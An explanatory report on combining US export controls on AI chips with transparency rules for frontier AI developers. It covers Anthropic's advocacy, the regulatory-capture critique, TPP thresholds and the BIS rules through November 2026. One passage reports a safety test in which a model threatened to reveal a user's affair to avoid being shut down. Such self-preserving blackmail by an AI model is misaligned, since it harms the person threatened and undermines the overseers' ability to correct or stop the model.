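# Combining Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Developers with Export Controls on Advanced Chips

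## What are the two measures, and who wants to combine them?

Governments try to manage the risks of highly capable AI with export controls on advanced chips and transparency rules for AI developers. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before supplying listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied broad controls to the chips that developers use to train AI models, mainly to keep them from China. Transparency rules are domestic regulations that require the companies building the most capable models to disclose how they test for serious dangers, what the tests showed and what they do about the results. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, but Congress has not.

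Export controls on advanced chips developed within trade and security policy, while transparency rules for frontier AI developers came out of the debate on AI safety. Since 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has asked for the two together, arguing that U.S. security depends on both.

### Why chips, and not data or ideas

An AI accelerator, or advanced chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and developers link such chips by the hundred thousand in data centres. To train a model, engineers feed it text and other data and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The calculation this requires is called compute, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces a file of learned numbers called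 the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Developers of "open-weight" models post their weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back afterwards.

A state that wants to build such models needs ideas, data, skilled people, electricity and chips. Ideas spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, and data is cheap to copy. Electricity is not a bottleneck for China. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, also credited China with a formidable pool of researchers. That left chips, and the machines that make them, as what Chhabra called "the single most significant, controllable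 factor" in the contest.

He spoke for a company with a stake in the issue, but the facts he cited about the industry are not in dispute. Very few firms design accelerators. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* reports that Nvidia's hardware powers most of the world's AI models, including Anthropic's. Factories in Taiwan make most of the American-designed chips. The most advanced chipmaking depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A government can require a licence at each of these points. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles this licensing and sets the performance thresholds above which a chip needs a licence.

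Licences on chips do not cover every way of developing a capable model. Chhabra complained that Chinese laboratories make up for scarce compute by distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, without any physical shipment across a border.

### Who would have to disclose, and what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and lawmakers who want to regulate such companies need a threshold to define them. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) suggested annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. Eleven months later, Anthropic (2026) suggested more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute to train a model, plus either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Both thresholds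 leave out nearly every company that works with AI.

Under the 2025 proposal, each of these developers would publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces the gravest risks of its models. It would also publish a system card, a summary of tests and results, whenever it released a model. Developers could black out passages that would endanger the public or the model's own security. Lying about compliance would be an offence.

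### The texts that pair them

Early in 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) responded on 6 March with a ten-page submission that covers chips at length and in detail. The company wanted export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for sale to China, and a smaller allowance for buyers in a middle tier of countries, who could then order just under 1,700 H100s (about $40 million worth) without review. It also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, and that BIS get more money for enforcement.

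The submission mentions disclosure only in its conclusion, where Anthropic asked the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they test their models and protect them from theft. Anthropic also asked the government to build up its own capacity to test models, and said that developers should have to run tests if evidence of critical security risks emerged. Anthropic's public summary of the submission listed six areas, including export controls but not a transparency standard.

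Anthropic connected the two subjects in one passage, warning that the theft of a single frontier model could badly damage the whole export-control regime because the thief would have a model trained on chips that the United States had refused to sell. A government that wants its chip controls to work therefore has a reason to know how well developers protect their model weights.

In June 2025, Republicans in Congress were considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in a *New York Times* essay, which The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes at length. He asked instead for a federal transparency standard that would legally require developers to adopt policies for testing their models, publish them, and be open about what they did with the results. He began with one of Anthropic's own tests, in which a model with access to a user's email threatened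 to reveal the man's affair unless he dropped a plan to shut it down. Anthropic had published that result voluntarily, and Amodei wanted the law to require such disclosure. He gave chips one sentence, approving of what the Trump administration had done "to clamp down on the export of A.I. chips to China".

Later that month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the two concerns together before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) said that winning the race to powerful AI was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", because the country also had to get safety right.

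The explicit pairing dates from July 2025, when Anthropic responded to the White House's Action Plan on the day of its release. Anthropic wrote that strict export controls and transparency standards "remain crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership". The plan endorsed denying compute to adversaries, but Anthropic objected that the administration had just reversed course and decided to allow exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But it argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory, which limits how much computing a model can do while it works on an answer. The plan also did less on disclosure than Anthropic had hoped, and the company again asked for a single national standard. It defended the two measures in separate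 sections and did not explain how one would help the other.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group whose listed priorities include both model transparency and export controls on AI chips (Anthropic, 2026), and in July it announced a further $20 million (Anthropic, 2026). In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described transparency laws and chip controls as measures that had kept options open and given warning of what was coming, but he wrote that they were "not enough" and called for mandatory testing.

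### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic stands to gain from both measures. It sells access to models, so a shortage of chips weakens its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia loses the chip sales. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, so a legal duty to publish one would add little to what it does now and would stop its American rivals from quietly withdrawing theirs.

Critics made the point early, at first about each measure separately. Nvidia was the first, in spring 2025, after Anthropic called for tighter export controls and described smugglers hiding chips in prosthetic baby bumps. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the chipmaker accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". The libertarian magazine Reason responded to the June essay with a similar attack on the disclosure rules. Its article *This AI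 Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argues that an established firm that asks for regulation will face less competition if it gets its way.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a dominant firm shapes the rules to protect itself. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, extended the accusation to both measures in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He described compliance rules and chip export controls as two of the three pillars of a plan to entrench the company. His argument about chips is odd because he also holds that the controls have failed to lock in an American advantage,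 and failed controls give Anthropic little protection from Chinese rivals.

Amodei gave his fullest reply a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's disclosure law, SB 53, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, recounts that when Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei went further and wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones.

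The exemption is a good answer to Miller's version of the complaint, that a ten-person start-up cannot afford to comply, because a start-up of that size falls outside every threshold Anthropic has proposed. It does not help competitors of Anthropic's own size, and it has no bearing on chips. The lost revenue is harder to weigh, because Amodei gave no figure and because refusing Chinese customers also makes a company's models harder to distil. Kahn accepts that large firms carry the cost of rules more easily, but doubts that safety rules do much to reduce competition.

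The critics also have stakes, most clearly Nvidia, which loses chip sales to the controls. The two measures also draw different levels of opposition. Reason's own expert, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, thought the blackmail test "very contrived" and considered fifty separate state laws a burden, but he called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go".

Much of the public case for combining the two measures comes from one company, Anthropic, which has a large lobbying budget. It spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). This affects how far to trust the evidence for the measures, though it doesn't determine whether they work.

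### Four meanings of "combine"

To combine the measures can mean at least four different things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The least demanding way to combine the two measures is coexistence, in which both are in force at the same time. Anthropic asks only for this in its reply to the Action Plan. Each measure must then be justified on its own merits, and neither may seriously damage the other.

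A stronger claim, roughly the one Clark made to the House committee, is that each measure covers a danger the other misses. Chip controls address the power of a rival state. In a 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to a medieval army facing Marines of the Second World War. The comparison is conjecture, but it conveys the fear of military inferiority. The other fear is that AI will make repression by authoritarian governments more effective. Disclosure addresses the risks from models built at home. Someone may misuse a model to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, careless testing may miss a fault that causes an accident, or developers may lose control of a model that acts against their intentions. Chip licensing does not show whether an American company tested its latest model properly, and an American disclosure law does not bind a laboratory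 in Hangzhou.

Some cases fall outside both measures. Anthropic's March 2025 submission describes tests of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Disclosure rules for American companies would not have applied to R1, and chip controls cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

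The measures could also share data and institutions. BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for security risks, are both part of the Commerce Department. Developers' reports on their tests and security might help officials decide which chips to control and where.

Finally, a government could make one measure a condition of the other, so that a country or company gets chips only if it accepts certain standards. Amodei's 2026 essay proposes a similar arrangement, in which a coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries once they meet the coalition's standards. In March 2025, Anthropic had proposed agreements of this type for countries with large data centres, but the terms concerned smuggling, export rules and dealings with the Chinese military, not disclosure of safety tests.

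### The four premises

The most ambitious argument for combining the two measures is that they would achieve more together than separately. Chip controls give American developers a lead, meaning the time by which their best models are ahead of China's. That lead gives them time to be careful, and disclosure lets the public and the government see whether they are. Four things have to be true for this to work.

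1. Controls slow the rival. China must fail to make up the shortage through smuggling, its own chip production, rented computing abroad or more efficient methods, at least for long enough to matter.
2. Disclosure does not give the lead back. The duty must neither delay American developers much nor teach their competitors how to catch up. Sacks denies something close to this when he argues that a regulator for AI would handicap the United States against a China that accepts no such constraints.
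3. The lead is spent on care. Developers, or a government that directs them, must use the extra time for testing and precaution. They could equally use it to race further ahead, or against one another.
4. Law and institutions can run both. Somebody needs the legal authority, the staff and the technical knowledge to enforce a licensing regime and a disclosure regime at once, in a country where the first is federal and the second, so far, belongs to the states.

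How much each premise matters depends on how the two rules are combined. If they merely coexist, the lead doesn't have to result in more care, because chip controls could still be worth having for military reasons and disclosure for domestic ones. The ambitious case for combining them fails if the lead doesn't result in more care. A scheme that makes chips conditional on disclosure depends most on institutions, because an official would have to check a developer's disclosures before the chips could ship.

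## How do chip export controls work?

American exporters can send most goods to most countries without a licence. BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires one only for certain combinations of item, destination, recipient and use. BIS has changed the licence requirements for AI chips several times since 2022, including twice in 2026.

### One shipment through the rules

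Suppose a server maker has an order for servers containing 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips, eight in each. The buyer runs a data centre in Malaysia and plans to rent most of the servers to a Chinese internet company. The servers will ship directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

The EAR cover this order even though no part of it passes through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, American licensing extends to chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology or equipment. For advanced chips, the rule applies worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

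The exporter then classifies the goods. Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them, so a chip is still controlled when it is inside a server. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mostly on its speed.

The next factor is the chip's destination. BIS applies its strictest rules to Macau and Country Group D:5, a list of 22 states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The licence requirement for these chips did not cover Malaysia until 19 November 2026.

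The controls depend on who receives the chips as well as where they are sent. Since November 2023 a company headquartered in a D:5 country has needed a licence wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. Some exporters wondered whether this requirement had lapsed when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance on 31 May 2026 confirmed that it still applied. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

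Finally, some uses, such as weapons work and military intelligence, have long required a licence whoever the customer is. In November 2026 BIS added data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, a provision aimed at orders like this one. Liability here depends on what the exporter knows. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use, so an exporter who ignores obvious signs is still liable.

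If any of these tests makes a licence necessary, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides with other agencies. The EAR set a review policy for each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial", the agencies refuse unless the applicant can show an unusual reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the application on its facts. Licences carry conditions, and breaking a condition is itself a violation. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also write to a single company to impose a licence requirement on named products or customers, without publishing a general rule. It used such a letter in 2025 to impose a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20.

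### Total processing performance

The measure of speed in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP). A chip that trains AI models spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products to a running total, a step that engineers call a multiply-accumulate and count as two operations. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

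Manufacturers' advertised speeds usually count both operations already, so in practice the calculation is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. BIS counts only the "dense" speed. Many chips can skip over zeros, so their manufacturers advertise a "sparse" speed that is twice as high.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same product. The H200 has the same processor with better memory, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. A B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion, which gives 36,000. When a chip's formats produce different values, BIS uses the highest. The B300's TPP of 54,000 comes from its very fast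 4-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Speed (trillions/s) × bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 3A090 thresholds |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | 334 |
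| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | about 8,000 | 223 |

The chip counts in the last column come from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which also gives TPP values for every chip here except the H20. The 12 million figure is the data-centre threshold of November 2026.

BIS set the current thresholds for single chips in October 2023. A chip falls in the main category of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800. Buyers could get around that limit by combining many smaller chips, so BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in the main category if its density is at least 5.92. A second category covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

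The H100 and H200 each have a TPP more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside the second category. Its TPP is 32 points too low, and its density of about 2.9 is also slightly too low.

### Why memory bandwidth matters as well

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but a chip running a model spends much of its time waiting for data. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory.

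An H20 has 15% of an H100's TPP, but it is faster at producing one token for one user from a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. The chip must read all 70 gigabytes of weights, which takes about 21 milliseconds on the H100, at 3,350 gigabytes per second, and 17.5 milliseconds on the H20, which has faster memory. The calculation needs around 140 billion operations, which take less than a tenth of a millisecond on the H100 and only about half a millisecond on the H20.

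In training, by contrast, the limit is calculation speed, because the developer already has the whole text and can process many thousands of tokens each time the chip reads the model's weights. Companies that run models also get more calculation from each reading by processing several users' requests together, which narrows the H20's advantage. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which limits how many requests they can group.

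A control on TPP alone therefore restricts training more than use. This distinction matters more now because developers train models partly by having them produce long chains of reasoning and rewarding the good ones. Producing those chains involves the same token-by-token work as using a model.

### From October 2022 to the H20 reversal

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the first broad controls on AI chips and on items for Chinese supercomputers. BIS justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing speed much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the computing speed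 of its best chips but had slower connections to other chips.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later. BIS dropped the test for connection speed and added one for performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then introduced the H20.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. In July the government agreed to allow H20 sales, and in August it arranged to receive 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the licensed sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged their companies from buying the chip. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

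### The January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, implements that announcement. Exporting an H200 to China still requires a licence, but BIS has replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just below both limits, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed them.

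To get the easier review, an exporter has to certify a long list of things.

- *Supply.* American customers will not wait longer for their chips because of the sale, and factories will not divert capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- *Volume.* The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States since its launch.
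- *Testing.* An independent American laboratory, with no stake in the deal, will confirm each shipment's technical specifications on American soil. It may test a sample.
- *Use.* No military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or have remote access to them.
- *Customers.* The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers, which the exporter describes to BIS along with the site's physical security. The exporter also lists any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there.

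A buyer that rents out computing power also needs BIS's approval before passing model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application.

The volume cap limits Nvidia's shipments of a chip to China to half the number it has shipped to American users. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send China up to half a million, or a third of the combined total. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) understates this limit when it describes the cap as keeping at least half of the supply for the American market. The cap also prevents Nvidia from repeating its approach with the H20, which it designed only for China, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero. BIS also limited the policy to products already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

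Several of these conditions protect American supply and do little to limit what China can do with the chips. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep the destination country's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States. The cap reflects this relative goal by growing with American sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in the agency's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

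Some conditions are also easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed but can't determine who will use the chip in Shenzhen a year later. To assess that, BIS starts from documents that the buyer supplies to the exporter. BIS reserves the right to verify the certifications by any method it chooses, but it has to do so inside China.

A 25% tariff accompanies the licence. On 14 January the White House imposed it on imported chips in the same performance range, but exempted those for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and the laboratory test must be done there. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States before it can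 go to China, and the government collects the tariff when it arrives. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct levy on the sale to China would have been hard to defend in court.

### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, the controls had a large gap. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country, because BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not an export. The renter receives results over a network, but no goods, software or technology. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because their data centres served Chinese customers.

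The January rule had already made exporters list remote users, and Morgan Lewis suggested at the time that BIS might be reconsidering its old position. BIS was indeed reconsidering, and an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) credited the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

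An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. This "aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The 1,000 H200s for Malaysia add up to about 15.8 million. If the Chinese tenant rents 800 of them, it has access to 12.7 million, and the server maker needs a licence. If it rents 700, the total is 11.1 million and this control does not apply, unless a linked site makes up the difference. Data centres count together when they share work over a network, even a purely digital one.

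The new line of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, is less than half the 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer have per year without a licence. With 758 H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, a developer would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which Anthropic's 2026 proposal begins to treat a developer as a frontier one. A single tenant just below the line therefore could not train a leading model quickly, but several tenants together might have more computing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not clearly say whether operators must combine the computing they give to separate restricted customers.

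**Knowing the customer's customer.** Besides checking its own buyer, a chip seller must now obtain information about how the foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Because missing information can block the sale, the seller has a reason to seek it, whereas under an ordinary knowledge test a seller may be safer with fewer facts.

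The duty also applies when a data centre's tenant, such as a Japanese firm, trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. To detect this, an operator may need to know what its tenants do for their clients, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that getting this information may require amending contracts.

**Changes after delivery.** BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same place. Whoever holds the chips then needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must hold a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and applying by that date is not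 enough. BIS did not define "significant volume" for these operators.

The control does not cover computing for recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to rank products or posts, as long as the exporter reports it and the system generates no new content. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States. Chips there have not left the country, so National Law Review concludes that the rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents them.

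**New destinations.** Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS chose these countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China, and it can add more countries. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. So the order for Malaysia needs a licence even if the Chinese tenant rents only 700 chips, unless the data centre belongs to an American group. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among preapproved entities are exempt. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Commerce may also act against countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions.

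**Chip factories.** A Chinese company could also design its own accelerator and have a foreign factory make it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this in January 2025 by adding checks for factories and for the firms that package and test finished chips. These companies had to presume that an advanced logic chip fell under 3A090 unless they could show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, and requires a licence when the designer is neither on BIS's approved list nor "authorized". Holland & Knight observes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, though Israel is a close American partner, because only Taiwan and certain groups of allied countries are eligible. Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption.

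The rule's legal basis is less secure than its detail suggests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend this power to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS avoided part of the problem by attaching the licence to the hardware and how its holder uses it. This approach works best for new shipments and is harder to defend when a foreign operator merely rents chips it lawfully owns to a new customer.

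BIS also reinterpreted an older provision. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now says this always included chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. The test has no minimum size, so the Malaysian order would need a licence at 700 chips as well as at 800 if those chips provide most of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that read the provision differently to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions about past arrangements contestable, and a court would presumably ask BIS to explain why it had told the cloud industry for years that selling computing power was not an export.

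### What Washington licensed and what reached China

Far fewer chips have reached China than the January rule allows. By July 2026 BIS had licensed more H200 buyers, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible. Ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, eventually received US approval, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia also sought approval to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the US government never granted it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

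Sales picked up in the autumn and then stopped. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October. She said that it was no longer shipping them and that its forecast included no more such sales. She gave no reason. Some outlets reported the whole sum as H200 revenue, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that the figure covers the entire Hopper family, the generation to which the H200 belongs, and that Nvidia gave no breakdown.

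By then the main obstacle was China's own restrictions on H200 imports, which were meant to push its companies towards domestic chips. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received around 10,000. The waiting chips had already passed the American controls, since Hong Kong counts as China under the EAR. The 600,000 figure may be too high. At about $23,500 each, the price implied by Anthropic's 2025 figure for H100s, that many chips would cost some $14 billion, while the quarter's licensed sales would pay for only about 100,000.

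Rented computing may have been a larger business than licensed chip sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China, at the autumn's rate, would have come to less than $10 billion a year. However, the Jefferies estimate covers the whole rule, including sales to the five new licence countries that have nothing to do with China. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

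China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Law firms were still advising clients to comply after that date. On 27 November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the rule as binding, and on 1 December, Holland & Knight set out its requirements as current law. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the rule, but the comment period does not delay the duty to comply.

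## How much do chip controls slow a rival?

By the end of 2026, American licensing and China's own import restrictions had kept most of Nvidia's best chips out of China. The case for combining transparency rules with export controls depends on this shortage holding Chinese developers back long enough to matter. They have far less compute than American developers, but their best models are only months behind.

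### What a shortage of chips can slow

Developers spend compute on training their largest models, on experiments, and on running finished models for users. A shortage affects each of these differently.

A large training run happens once per model, and a developer with half the chips can do the same run in twice the time. A company or government can also gather its scarce chips in one place and give most of them to one project. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute could therefore match the rival's largest run if it put off other work. But the chips have to share a very fast network, and a run that lasts a year may produce a model that is already out of date.

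Before a large training run, researchers test many ideas on smaller models, and most fail. If chip controls reduce their compute, the number of ideas they can test in a month falls roughly in proportion. A developer that is behind can skip some of this work by copying published methods. The compute shortage would hurt it more if it caught up and had to develop its own.

A chip shortage is hardest to work around when the chips are needed to run models. If one copy of a large model fills a server with eight chips, 8,000 chips can run 1,000 copies and 4,000 chips can run 500. Running the chips for longer doesn't make up for having fewer, because users need answers quickly. The number of copies limits how many customers a company can serve, and how much programming, research or hacking a state could hand over to AI systems. However, running models depends more on memory bandwidth than on calculation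 speed, and Chinese chips are closer to Nvidia's in bandwidth than in speed.

The controls therefore probably have a modest effect on the quality of China's best model, and a larger effect on how many experiments Chinese developers run and how widely they deploy their models. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, measure only model quality.

### How much compute each country has

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models. Its import database combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so computing that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia does not count as China's.

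Figures for China are less certain than those for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and because China discloses little. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how two of its writers estimated the total in different ways. One added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the rated computing speed of one H100, so an H200 also counts as one. The other, who had not seen that figure, estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. The second method involved a lot of guesswork, and the second writer accepted that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

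The size of single sites matters more for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

**Chinese production.** Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100 but similar memory bandwidth.

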